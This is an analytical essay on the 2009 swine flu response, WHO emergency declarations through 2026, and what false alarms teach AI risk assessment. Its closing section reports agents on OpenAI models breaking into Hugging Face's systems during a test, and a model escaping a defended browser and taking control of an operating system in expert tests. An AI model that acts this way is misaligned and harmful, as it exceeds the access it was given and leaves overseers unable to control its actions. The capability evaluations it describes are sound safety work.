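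Dobson and colleagues, including Arnold Monto of WHO's Emergency Committee, reanalysed Roche's trials in 2015. Among patients with confirmed influenza, 0.6 per cent of those on oseltamivir were admitted to hospital, against 1.7 per cent of those on a placebo. The trials are better evidence than the hospital records, but few participants were admitted. Cochrane's reviewers gave more weight to the results for all participants, infected or not.

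Cochrane's approach is more useful for judging a stockpile. During the pandemic, England let people with symptoms obtain antivirals by telephone or online without seeing a doctor, and many of them did not have influenza. The drug does less on average for everyone with a fever and a cough than for confirmed cases. Britain also gave it to healthy contacts of the sick. In late May 2009, its health protection agency wanted to stop dosing whole schools because many children had side effects and large numbers never finished the course. Ministers continued the policy for the time being.

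There is still a case for holding some antivirals, since doctors had little else to give a severely ill patient before a vaccine arrived. Stockpiling enough for 80 per cent of the population is much harder to justify.

### How the official reviews judged it

Hine found the British response "proportionate and effective". Her terms of reference were to judge decisions by what ministers knew when they made them, and she used hindsight sparingly. She interviewed almost 100 people, including Flynn and staff of both vaccine suppliers. On the vaccine order, she accepted several interviewees' argument that the real question was how much a country would pay for insurance against a very severe virus.

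Hine's account of how ministers decided to buy the vaccine is less favourable than her verdict. They first decided on 11 May 2009, before officials had set out all the options. The advice on how many people to cover dated from October 2007 and concerned a stockpile against H5N1. Neither the government's scientific advisory group nor its vaccine committee explicitly discussed coverage again for the new virus. Officials did not ask their behavioural scientists how many people would accept the vaccine. Ministers told Hine that buying enough for everyone was the only decision they felt comfortable making.

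Hine says she "entirely" understands this and doesn't criticise it. But an insurance buyer normally compares prices and levels of cover, and on her own evidence ministers hardly did. Some witnesses told her that a smaller order would almost certainly have been enough and that Britain could have bought more later. She answered that a severe virus would have put intense pressure on production. That is a fair argument against waiting to order, but it doesn't show that 100 per cent cover was the right amount.

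Oliver (2011), in *How far did the UK government over-respond*, argues that ministers bought too much vaccine and gave out antivirals too freely, at an extra cost of perhaps £500 million. He says ambiguity aversion, the tendency to avoid options whose odds are unknown, led ministers to neglect what else the money could have bought. This explanation fits Hine's interviews well, but his figure looks high, since it almost equals the £505 million she counts for all drugs and vaccines during the response.

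The French auditors were harsher. Meunier, in *Question écrite n° 105905*, a question to the health minister, quotes their 2011 annual report, which found a "disproportion majeure" between the scale of the money and organisation and the small share of people vaccinated. Their detailed criticisms bear more directly on what ministers could have done at the time:

- France used an exemption meant for defence contracts to avoid competitive tendering, which the auditors considered irregular.
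- Ministers said that the manufacturers had ruled out any clause letting France reduce its order, but the auditors found no written sign that anyone had seriously asked for one, and Spain and some of Baxter's customers had such terms.
- The national plan assumed a virus like H5N1 and 91,000 to 210,000 French deaths, and it was too rigid for a milder one.

Milon disputes some of this, pointing out that only a few firms could make the vaccine quickly and that countries with smaller orders had to accept the same terms. But Hine's account supports the auditors on the main point. Baxter agreed to a break clause with Britain in 2009, although GSK refused.

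A separate Senate inquiry examined the role of the drug companies, and Milon writes that its findings largely match the auditors'. Its members thought it logical to plan for a grave threat, but did not accept that a plan for the worst case would automatically suit a lesser one. The chairman of the inquiry in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, complained that WHO had refused to testify although it had testified elsewhere. France's High Council for Public Health told the same inquiry that it had taken no part in the decision to vaccinate the whole population.

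The European Parliament declined to set up a committee of investigation in 2010. In a March 2011 resolution, it asked WHO to include severity in its definition of a pandemic and called for experts' declarations of interest to be public.

The reviewers disagree less than their verdicts suggest. Hine judged whether it was reasonable to buy, and the auditors judged how well France bought. A government can reasonably decide to buy and still handle the purchase badly. Like the auditors, Hine wanted contracts that let governments change the quantity. She also advised ministers to choose openly, early in a pandemic, between preparing for the worst case and preparing for the most likely one.

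### A rule for deciding whether to act

The rule behind the defence of WHO, which weighs the harm that preparing might prevent against its cost, can separate these two judgments if it also counts the cost of a false alarm. A government should act if

p × e × L > C + (1 − p) × D

where p is the chance that the pandemic will be severe, e is the share of the harm that acting would prevent, L is the loss in a severe pandemic, C is the cost of acting, and D is the later cost of being believed less after a false alarm. Solving for p gives the lowest chance at which acting is worthwhile:

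p > (C + D) ÷ (e × L + D)

The American vaccine order of 22 May 2009 cost $932 million. If a severe pandemic would kill 200,000 Americans and the vaccine would prevent a fifth of those deaths, it would save 40,000 lives. American agencies used different values for a life. At $9 million, near the top of their range, those lives are worth $360 billion. If D is zero, the order is worthwhile whenever the chance of a severe pandemic exceeds 0.26 per cent, or about 1 in 390. At $6 million a life, the threshold rises to 0.39 per cent.

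One objection is that almost any new flu virus that spreads between people would meet so low a threshold, so meeting it is very weak evidence that this particular alarm was sound. By this arithmetic, a government could place the same order for more than 380 harmless viruses in a row and still be right if the next one was severe. Nobody in May 2009 could have distinguished a chance of 0.26 per cent from one of 0.1 or 1 per cent.

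The reply is that insurance often works this way, since most people who insure a house against fire never claim, and they aren't foolish to pay. But a householder knows the premium and can be confident that the insurer will pay out. The 0.26 per cent figure is based on too low a cost for the response and too much confidence that it would work.

The American health department spent $4.17 billion, more than the cost of the vaccine order. That spending puts the threshold at 1.2 per cent. The vaccine also prevented far less than a fifth of deaths. If the calculation instead uses 3 per cent, the middle of the CDC researchers' range, the threshold rises to 7.7 per cent.

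D is the hardest term to estimate, and the figure here is only an illustration. Suppose a false alarm makes people slower to accept vaccine next time, so that the next response prevents 18 per cent of deaths instead of 20. In a pandemic that would kill 200,000 people, 4,000 more people would die, a loss valued at $36 billion. If there is a one-in-four chance of such a pandemic while people still remember the false alarm, D is $9 billion.

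| Cost of acting (C) | Share of deaths prevented (e) | Cost of lost belief (D) | Chance needed to justify acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| $932 million | 20 per cent | 0 | 0.26 per cent |
| $4.17 billion | 20 per cent | 0 | 1.2 per cent |
| $4.17 billion | 20 per cent | $9 billion | 3.6 per cent |
| $4.17 billion | 3 per cent | 0 | 7.7 per cent |
| $4.17 billion | 3 per cent | $9 billion | 21 per cent |

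The threshold rises about eightyfold from the top row to the bottom, though the virus is the same. D is also unlikely to stay fixed. After ten false alarms in a row, hardly anyone would come for the vaccine, and e would fall towards zero. A government therefore can't use the low threshold again and again, as the objection imagined it could. But the rule leaves out the trust that officials lose if they stay silent and the disease turns out to be severe, and counting that would lower the threshold.

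Oliver's point about neglected alternatives raises the threshold for p again. The rule compares the cost of acting with the official value of a life, but a health minister could spend the money on something else. If other health programmes could save a life for every $1 million, the $4.17 billion spent on the pandemic could have saved 4,170 lives elsewhere, compared with an expected 40,000 × p. Acting is then worthwhile only if p is above about 10 per cent, even if the vaccine prevents a fifth of deaths and D is zero. Ulrich Keil had made a similar complaint about neglected alternatives in Strasbourg.

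The decision depends on how likely a severe pandemic seemed in May 2009. One of the twentieth century's three flu pandemics had been catastrophic, and the only well-known estimate of the new virus's deadliness implied about 300,000 American deaths. On 19 May, British advisers thought the death rate was probably near the lower end of a range from 0.2 to 1.4 per cent. Even 0.2 per cent would have meant about 31,000 British deaths if a quarter of the population had caught the virus. An official who put the chance of a severe pandemic at 10 per cent would not have been reckless.

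At a 10 per cent chance, the American order was worth the money in every row of the table except the last. That row is too strict a test because it uses a 3 per cent effect that became known only afterwards. In May, officials still hoped to have vaccine before the autumn wave. Britain's response was also worth the money. Assuming 65,000 deaths, a fifth of them preventable, and the official value of £1.6 million for each life, spending £587 million is justified if the chance exceeds 2.8 per cent.

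The rule gives much less support to the purchases governments made last and kept longest. Doses for healthy people unlikely to become seriously ill prevented fewer deaths than doses for pregnant women and the chronically ill, so e was lower for the second half of a universal order than for the first. By December p had fallen too, since the virus had been through two waves in the United States without becoming more dangerous. A minister who applied the rule again that month would have cancelled whatever the contract allowed. Break clauses matter because they let a government order early, while p is still uncertain, and stop paying once it falls.

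The rule also shows why WHO and health ministries could reasonably disagree. WHO did not pay for the vaccine, so C fell almost entirely on governments, while WHO bore much of D. An agency in that position has to be careful not to overlook what precaution costs governments.

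## Whether the episode weakened later warnings

The rule for deciding when to act on a warning used an illustrative figure for D, the credibility that officials lose after a false alarm. Paul Flynn had predicted such a loss. He could have been right because people believed later warnings less or because WHO became slower to issue them. Each possibility needs its own evidence, since WHO could have become more hesitant even if the public had forgotten the episode.

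A causal claim is documented when records or before-and-after measurements show that the cause had the claimed effect. It is only plausible when the evidence fits both it and other explanations, and unsupported when nobody has produced evidence for it.

### Vaccine refusal and trust after 2009

Only four of 30 European countries reported in 2010 that they had met their vaccination targets, according to *The swine flu vaccine, public attitudes, and researcher interpretations* (Carlsen and Glenton, 2016). The paper reviews 16 qualitative studies from nine countries, mostly interviews and focus groups. The surveys it cites suggest that people weighed their risk from the disease against the risk from the vaccine, and that many thought swine flu too mild to justify an injection of unknown safety.

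Most of the original researchers concluded that people were uninformed and that more information would have persuaded them. Carlsen and Glenton instead think the doubts were legitimate, because the authorities themselves lacked the information to settle them. The narcolepsy cases that came to light in August 2010 support this view.

In November 2009, researchers in Istanbul were already asking health workers why they resisted the vaccine. The pandemic warning was still in force, and Wolfgang Wodarg did not table his motion alleging a fake pandemic until a month later. Milder versions of the charge had been in the press since July and may have had some influence, but the claim that the accusations caused the refusal is unsupported.

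The evidence on trust is better. Adrian Bangerter and colleagues mailed a questionnaire to 2,400 people in Switzerland in spring 2009 and again in spring 2010, and 602 people answered both times. Their trust fell in almost all the institutions on the list, which included WHO, the Swiss government and the drug industry. People who had trusted medical organisations more in 2009 were also more likely to get vaccinated, which suggests that trust affects what people do. The cause of the fall is less certain, because the survey had no comparison group, only a quarter of the sample answered twice, and trust may simply have returned to normal after rising early in the outbreak.

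The largest change was in France. The share of adults opposed to vaccination in general rose from under 10 per cent in 2005 to 38 per cent in 2010. Uptake of the seasonal flu vaccine among people the health service advises to have it fell from about 60 per cent in the winter of 2009–10 to about 52 per cent the next winter, and kept falling for several years. By 2016 opposition to vaccination had fallen, but only to about a quarter of adults.

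Some of this very likely came from 2009, since the survey was taken before and after the pandemic. But the French had much to object to besides WHO's alarm. Their government had bypassed family doctors, bought far too much vaccine and then burned it. In 2010 the country also learned that a diabetes drug, Mediator, had probably killed hundreds of people while regulators left it on sale. It is plausible and well supported that the French vaccination campaign damaged trust in vaccines. The claim that WHO's declaration did so, apart from the campaign, is weaker, and the surveys can't test it.

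### The swine flu that never came

The United States had been through a clearer false alarm in 1976. That February a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a swine flu virus that scientists thought was related to the 1918 virus. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. More than 40 million people received the vaccine from October, but the virus never spread beyond the base. The government stopped the programme on 16 December after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The vaccine caused about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

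In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), their study of the campaign, Harvey Fineberg and the political scientist Richard Neustadt blamed experts who were overconfident in theories built on very little evidence, and officials who committed themselves to more than they had to. The officials could have decided in March to make the vaccine and waited to decide on injecting it until they knew whether the virus was spreading. They also never settled in advance what evidence would make them reconsider. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the officials had paid too little attention to the long-term credibility of the health agencies.

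That last criticism was a warning, made without measuring any loss of credibility. Later events give it only mixed support. The federal government began a childhood immunisation drive in 1977, and by the early 1980s more than nine in ten children had their vaccines when they started school. But states were enforcing laws that required this, so the figure is weak evidence of trust. In 2009 Americans used a much larger share of their vaccine than the French, who had not had a fiasco like the one in 1976. Lasting damage from that episode is therefore plausible at most.

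David Sencer, the CDC's director, lost his post in early 1977 because of the 1976 swine flu affair. Anyone who later had to decide whether to warn the public about a flu virus knew what had happened to him, but the CDC still issued warnings in April 2009.

### What tornado warnings show about crying wolf

Pandemics are too rare for researchers to measure how people's responses change as false alarms accumulate. Weather researchers have much better data because tornado warnings are common, and about three-quarters of those in the United States are false alarms.

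Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter published the strongest evidence that false alarms do harm in 2009. They compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with the share of warnings in each area that had been false, using regression to allow for other differences between tornadoes and places. A rise of one standard deviation in the false-alarm share, a typical amount of variation between areas, was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries. They did not observe what people did in response to warnings, and places with many false alarms may differ in ways the regression missed.

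Surveys have produced conflicting results on whether false alarms make people less likely to act on later warnings. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in American counties with more false tornado alarms were less likely to take protective action. But residents' impressions of how often warnings were wrong did not match the real rate, which is a problem for the theory that false alarms erode trust, since people can only lose trust over errors they notice. JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern states and found that neither the real false-alarm rate nor the number of warnings predicted whether people would shelter. Those who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to do so.

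The casualty data deserve more weight than the surveys, because people may not do what they tell interviewers they would. But the casualty data are one set of correlations, and hurricane research suggests otherwise. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied coastal residents in the Carolinas in 1996, after Hurricane Bertha prompted evacuations and Hurricane Fran followed within two months. They found that the false alarm over Bertha had little to do with people's decisions about Fran.

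The tornado percentages can't be carried straight into the calculation of D. In that example a severe pandemic would kill 160,000 Americans with a working vaccine, and the false alarm added 4,000 deaths. Raising that toll by 12 per cent instead would add 19,200 deaths, nearly five times as many. Raising it by 29 per cent would add 46,400, more than the 40,000 lives the vaccine could save, so the upper figure can't apply. People also experience one false alarm in a decade differently from several each spring. The tornado studies make it plausible that D is more than zero, but they don't show how large it is.

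In a laboratory experiment, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked volunteers to decide whether to salt a town's roads each night, using advice from a forecasting aid that sometimes raised false alarms. Slightly reducing the false alarms did not significantly change how often the volunteers followed the advice. Telling them the probability of frost improved both their compliance and their decisions. This improvement supports Peter Sandman and Jody Lanard's recommendation to state the uncertainty along with the warning.

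### The Ebola emergency of 2014

On 23 March 2014 WHO announced an outbreak in Guinea of Ebola, an often fatal fever that spreads through body fluids. Margaret Chan declared an international health emergency 138 days later, on 8 August, when nearly 1,000 people had died. The outbreak eventually killed more than 11,000. In 2009 she had declared an emergency over swine flu on the day her Emergency Committee first met.

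Many of the same people were still in charge. Besides Chan, Keiji Fukuda was still a senior official and Gregory Hartl was still a spokesman. *Leader of WHO parries critics* (2015), a New York Times article published in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, reported that some of Chan's critics and supporters wondered whether 2009 had made her "gun-shy". She said it had not. A former WHO official told the Times, "We are not forgiven if politicians perceive we might have gotten it wrong."

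The best record of what officials were thinking is a set of internal messages that the Associated Press obtained in March 2015. CBS News' *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show* reports that on 4 June a WHO scientist told Sylvie Briand, then head of the department for epidemic diseases, that senior staff in Africa had proposed declaring an emergency. Briand replied that a declaration would not help control the outbreak and might harm the countries, and that diplomacy might work better for now. On 10 June she, Fukuda and others advised Chan that even convening an Emergency Committee "could be seen as a hostile act".

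The quoted messages are about angry governments, damaged economies and the pilgrimage to Mecca, and none mentions swine flu. A WHO Ebola expert wrote that Guinean officials were reporting only confirmed cases to reassure foreigners working in the mines. There is therefore documentary evidence that worry about the affected states shaped the advice Chan received. A WHO spokeswoman nonetheless said that political considerations "did not play a role", according to CTV News' *Politics played no role in Ebola emergency declaration*. Her statement is hard to reconcile with the memo of 10 June, and that conflict is a reason not to rely too heavily on Chan's denial that 2009 mattered.

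The most direct evidence that the episode weakened later warnings comes from the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), six outside experts led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam in Britain. In May the panel wrote that it was "still unclear" why early warnings had failed, according to Medical Xpress' *Experts denounce WHO's slow Ebola response* (2015). In July it found "significant and unjustifiable delays" and listed the causes, which included earlier criticism of WHO for declaring an emergency over H1N1, fear of challenging governments, worry about trade and a lack of data.

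The panel had met senior WHO staff, so the entry probably reflects something they heard. But its members cited no witness or document for the claim and did not say how much this factor had mattered. The entry is also slightly inaccurate, because critics in 2010 mostly attacked the June 2009 pandemic declaration, not the April emergency. CMAJ (2015), the Canadian medical journal, went further than the panel and described WHO as "smarting" from the criticism. *WHO is responsible for the failure on Ebola?*, by political scientists in Duck of Minerva, was more careful and offered the swine flu experience as one potential reason.

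WHO's handling of other diseases also counts against the idea that it had become generally reluctant to raise alarms. In May 2014, while Ebola was spreading, Chan declared an emergency over polio. Chatham House's *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015) pointed out that she had convened a committee nine times on MERS, a respiratory virus from the Middle East, without declaring an emergency. She could have convened one on Ebola to draw attention to it. Polio was an easier decision, though, since a vaccine existed and governments had been paying for eradication for decades.

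Besides pressure from governments, the remaining explanations are budget cuts and misjudgment. WHO's budget had fallen after the financial crisis, and its outbreak department shrank by about a fifth in 2013. These documented cuts help to explain why WHO sent too few experienced people to West Africa. They explain the late declaration poorly, because a declaration costs almost nothing, though overstretched staff may have understood the outbreak later than they should have. WHO may also simply have misjudged the outbreak. Earlier Ebola outbreaks had been small, and reported cases fell in the spring of 2014. Hartl told reporters in April that this outbreak was no different from previous ones. The panel lists late understanding of the outbreak among the causes, and the public statements support this.

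The memory of 2009 may plausibly have contributed to the delay, but the direct evidence is one entry in a list and remarks by people who were guessing at Chan's state of mind. The claim that it was the main cause is unsupported.

The Ebola epidemic also tested whether governments still believed WHO. After Chan declared an emergency, more than 40 countries imposed travel or trade restrictions that went beyond what WHO had recommended. Bruce Aylward, who led WHO's Ebola work, said that people had responded to the alarm by trying to keep travellers out. CIDRAP's *Documents shed new light on WHO's slow Ebola response* noted that some experts doubted an earlier declaration would have solved the problems, but these governments had not learned to ignore WHO's alarms.

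The emergency fund and the reserve of health workers that the Review Committee had proposed did not exist when Ebola spread in 2014. The panel that assessed the Ebola response thought the world would have been in a far better position if governments had carried out the committee's recommendations. It is documented that governments neglected them, but not that they did so because they thought 2009 had been a false alarm. Governments were cutting budgets of every kind, which could also explain the neglect.

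### Declarations from Zika to mpox

| Emergency | Declared | Part played by the Emergency Committee | Known toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu | 25 April 2009 | Advised it at its first meeting | Outbreaks in Mexico and the United States |
| Polio | 5 May 2014 | Advised it at its first meeting | Fewer than 100 cases that year |
| Ebola, West Africa | 8 August 2014 | Advised it at its first meeting | Nearly 1,000 deaths |
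| Zika | 1 February 2016 | Advised it at its first meeting | Clusters of birth defects, cause not yet proven |
| Ebola, Democratic Republic of the Congo | 17 July 2019 | Advised it at its fourth meeting | More than 1,600 deaths |
| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | Advised it a week after failing to agree | 7,818 cases in 19 countries |
| Mpox | 23 July 2022 | Divided, with nine members against and six in favour | 17,186 cases in 75 countries |
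| Mpox, new variant | 14 August 2024 | Advised it at its first meeting | More than 15,600 cases and 537 deaths |
| Ebola, Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda | 17 May 2026 | Had not yet met | 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in Congo |

A standing reluctance to harm poor countries explains WHO's delays over Ebola in West Africa in 2014 and in Congo in 2018–20 better than memories of swine flu do. During the Congolese outbreak, WHO's emergency committee declined three times to advise declaring an emergency, because it thought a declaration would bring no added benefit and might hurt the country's economy. Briand had given much the same reasons in June 2014. WHO was quick in 2009, slow in 2014 and quick again over Zika, which could suggest that it was overcorrecting for the latest criticism. But that would not explain the delay over Congo, when the criticism over West Africa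 was still fresh.

The effect on the COVID-19 warning is harder to judge. The emergency committee could not agree on 22 and 23 January 2020 whether the outbreak was an international emergency, and Chan's successor, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one a week later. An independent panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf concluded in 2021 that he could have declared it on 22 January. The panel mainly blamed the International Health Regulations, which it considered too slow and cautious for a fast-moving respiratory virus.

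WHO waited longer to use the word "pandemic", which by then had no formal place in the Regulations. On 24 February Tedros said that the word did not fit the facts but "may certainly cause fear". He used it on 11 March, when there were 118,000 cases in 114 countries. Clark and Sirleaf's panel found that many governments had waited until then to act, and called February a lost month. If 2009 still influenced WHO, it probably did so by delaying its use of the word, since critics had spent years accusing it of frightening the world with it. This is plausible, but no document or testimony comparable to the Ebola panel's list supports it.

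Critics made nearly the same accusations during the COVID-19 pandemic. In March 2020 Wodarg argued that coronaviruses circulate every winter and that nobody would have noticed this one without a laboratory test. In December he and Michael Yeadon, a former Pfizer scientist, petitioned the European Medicines Agency to halt vaccine trials. In 2021 he published a book whose German title means *False Pandemics*. Other campaigners cited the web page that WHO had edited in May 2009 as proof that it could now call anything a pandemic. COVID-19 would also have met the old wording. WHO later estimated about 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021.

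Swine flu gave Wodarg an audience because he could point to an earlier alarm that had proved exaggerated. Whether it made the public less willing to believe in COVID-19 is harder to say. In late March 2020, 26 per cent of French adults said they would refuse a vaccine if one existed. By the end of 2021 about nine in ten had taken one, but by then the government required proof of vaccination, recovery or a negative test to enter a café. Swedes had more reason for distrust in one respect, since about 60 per cent had taken the swine flu vaccine and some of their children developed narcolepsy. Yet more than four in five Swedes over 12 had a COVID-19 vaccine. The episode may plausibly have done lasting harm to belief in France, but it probably did not in Sweden.

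The episode may also have made the French government less willing to prepare for a pandemic. In 2009 it held about 1 billion surgical masks and 700 million of a more protective kind. When COVID-19 arrived it had about 117 million surgical masks and none of the more protective kind. Officials gave several reasons for the fall, including a decision to make employers responsible for their own stocks and the discovery that many old masks were unusable. Roselyne Bachelot, the health minister whom opponents had mocked in 2010 for buying too much, thought the mockery had made her successors unwilling to spend. Her explanation is plausible, and surveys of public trust would not detect such an effect on ministers.

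The WHO's response to mpox, a disease related to smallpox, is the clearest evidence that it was no longer afraid of being called alarmist. In July 2022 Tedros declared an emergency against the advice of most of his committee, when only five people had died outside Africa.

### How WHO rebuilt the alarm

The 2009 episode led to some documented changes at WHO. In interim guidance published in 2013, WHO said it was applying the lessons of the H1N1 pandemic and replaced its six numbered phases with four named ones: interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition. This removed the old top phase, on which many national plans had depended. WHO also began to name the members of its emergency committees while the committees were still at work.

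In 2015, Stocking's panel found a different fault, that the Director-General could declare only a full emergency or nothing. The panel proposed an intermediate alert, and Stocking told CMAJ that waiting for the full decision was "too late". WHO referred the idea to a review committee (WHO, 2015). The committee supported it, but governments never adopted it.

They added a level at the top instead. Amendments to the Regulations, which the World Health Assembly adopted in June 2024 and which took effect in September 2025, created the "pandemic emergency". An infectious disease must already be an international health emergency and must also meet four conditions:

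- It has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, coordinated international action that involves whole governments and societies.

The new category comes close to what WHO's critics wanted in 2010, since a virus that spreads widely while hospitals cope no longer qualifies on spread alone. It would not have settled the argument in June 2009, because although most hospitals were coping, Chan could have said that they were at high risk of not coping, and nobody could have proved her wrong. COVID-19 drove the negotiations, so crediting the new category to the swine flu critics is unsupported. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025.

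WHO first had to choose between the two levels in May 2026, when Bundibugyo virus, a rare type of Ebola, was spreading in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. On 17 May Tedros declared an international health emergency but not a pandemic emergency, according to WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Congo then had 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, according to ECDC's *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026). Tedros told reporters that he was the first Director-General to declare an emergency before convening the committee (WHO, 2026). He had consulted both countries' health ministers, and the committee met two days after the declaration.

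The declaration came two days after the outbreak was announced, compared with 138 days in 2014, but it did not contain the disease. By 17 November, WHO (2026) had counted more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths. Axadle's *DRC’s Ebola crisis deepens as WHO maintains its response* reported that infections and deaths had grown about twice as fast as in the first six months of the West African epidemic, amid armed conflict, attacks on health workers and shortages of staff and supplies. The early alarm may still have saved lives, since nobody knows how the outbreak would have gone without it. But the comparison makes it harder to blame the late declaration of 2014 for most of the deaths in West Africa, whatever part the memory of swine flu played in the delay.

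## What the episode teaches people who assess AI risks

Companies that build artificial intelligence now publish warnings about their own products, often before anyone can measure the harm. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, has issued two that can be compared with WHO's in 2009. In July 2025 it warned that a new model might help people make biological weapons, and in August 2026 that another might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. It confirmed the second warning within a month, but the first is still unresolved.

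Writers on AI have mostly discussed false alarms in general. Katja Grace, who studies AI risk, points out on her blog worldspiritsockpuppet that the boy in the fable was lying, whereas people are now accused of "crying wolf" when they honestly warned of a danger that didn't materialize. She argues that if the wolf does a hundred times as much harm as a wasted alarm, up to ninety-nine false alarms are worth it, but her calculation leaves out the harm done when people stop believing alarms. She says people have asked her whether AI safety advocates cried wolf about an earlier OpenAI model, and that she knows of nobody who did.

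In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander admits that repeated false alarms about an American president's mental decline lulled him into thinking the doubters had won the argument, when the danger needed constant watching. He sees the same mistake in the debate over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required tests of AI models slightly larger than the largest at the time.

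*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* offers a closer parallel to the quarrel over WHO's motives. In this theoretical study, two rival companies each hold private evidence of danger. Each fears losing its place in the race and may suspect the other of inflating the risk, so they can fail to act together even after a compelling warning. A company that discloses only its most alarming evidence can undermine trust in everything it shares.

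The detailed comparison with WHO's conduct that follows is not taken from any of these writers.

### The warning about biology

In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which could carry out multi-step tasks for its user. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for classifying models by dangerous capability, a model is rated "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI treated the agent as High although it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this. It therefore activated extra safeguards, including refusals of suspicious requests and expert review of requests that its systems flagged. Fortune (2025) quoted Boaz Barak of OpenAI as saying that a release without such measures would have been "deeply irresponsible".

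OpenAI stated its uncertainty alongside its warning, as Sandman and Lanard had wanted WHO to do. Semafor's headline, *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025), still presented the possibility as a fact, although the article's first sentence said "might". *Risky Business*, published by NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the company for acting without definitive evidence.

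That same summer Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 people with almost no laboratory experience work in a Massachusetts laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the newest language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Three core tasks stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the researchers chose a harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed all three tasks.

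This is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists, since 73 of the 77 people with access to them failed. It's much weaker evidence that the chatbots gave no help. So few people succeeded in either group that the results are consistent with anything from a three-quarters cut in the success rate to a 2.6-fold rise. That range includes the rough doubling, from 18.8 to 40.4 per cent, that the researchers assumed AI would produce when they planned the trial.

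On smaller measures, the people with AI did somewhat better. 68.8 per cent of them succeeded in growing cells, against 55.3 per cent of the others, and a larger share of them reached each of 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. Pooling all the tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold improvement, with an uncertainty range of 0.74 to 2.62. But the models often produced wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single chatbot.

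Hong and colleagues don't list ChatGPT agent among their models. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same precautionary label in August 2025, and participants got access to it on day 28 of 39. The participants were all beginners working alone, and they didn't have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project. The researchers ran the models without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so OpenAI's safeguards can't explain the low success rate. They also warn against reading the result as a worst case.

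Novices gain far more from AI on computer-based tasks than in the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on eight sets of biosecurity tasks as novices with only the internet. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), that study had 57 participants and used models of the same generation as the laboratory trial. The difficulty of laboratory work therefore probably explains more of the gap between the two results than the models do.

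Developers' reports on 2026 models have not settled the matter. Reflection, an AI company, had novices write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, some with its model Beam and some with a rival, Kimi K3. The trial involved no laboratory work. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company concluded that, given the small sample and one outlier, "neither model offers material bio uplift" to novices. That doesn't follow, because a small, noisy sample leaves the question open. OpenAI rated both of the GPT-6.2 models it released in November 2026 as High in biology and chemistry.

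OpenAI's July 2025 precaution seems to have been proved neither right nor wrong. The company said only that it could not rule out a danger, and the best trial so far did not rule one out either.

### The warning about cyberattacks

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, a model still in development. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and write working attacks on them. A model also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, given only a goal.

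OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official as saying the company had voluntarily told the administration about the delay. Some of the caution came from a separate incident, in which agents running on OpenAI's earlier models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks afterwards.

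The confirmation came on 1 September in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100 per cent on a standard test of writing attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model's training data contained some of the answers, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra did far better on the new test than its predecessor and found two unknown flaws while taking it. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and gained full control of a well-defended operating system.

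Outsiders have since found evidence that supports the same conclusion. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that Mozilla rated 81 Firefox flaws found with a specialised version of Astra as high severity. Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest simulated company network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that they succeeded in all 23 completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A setup error had started the models further inside the network than the researchers intended, so the test shows little about how well they can break in from outside.

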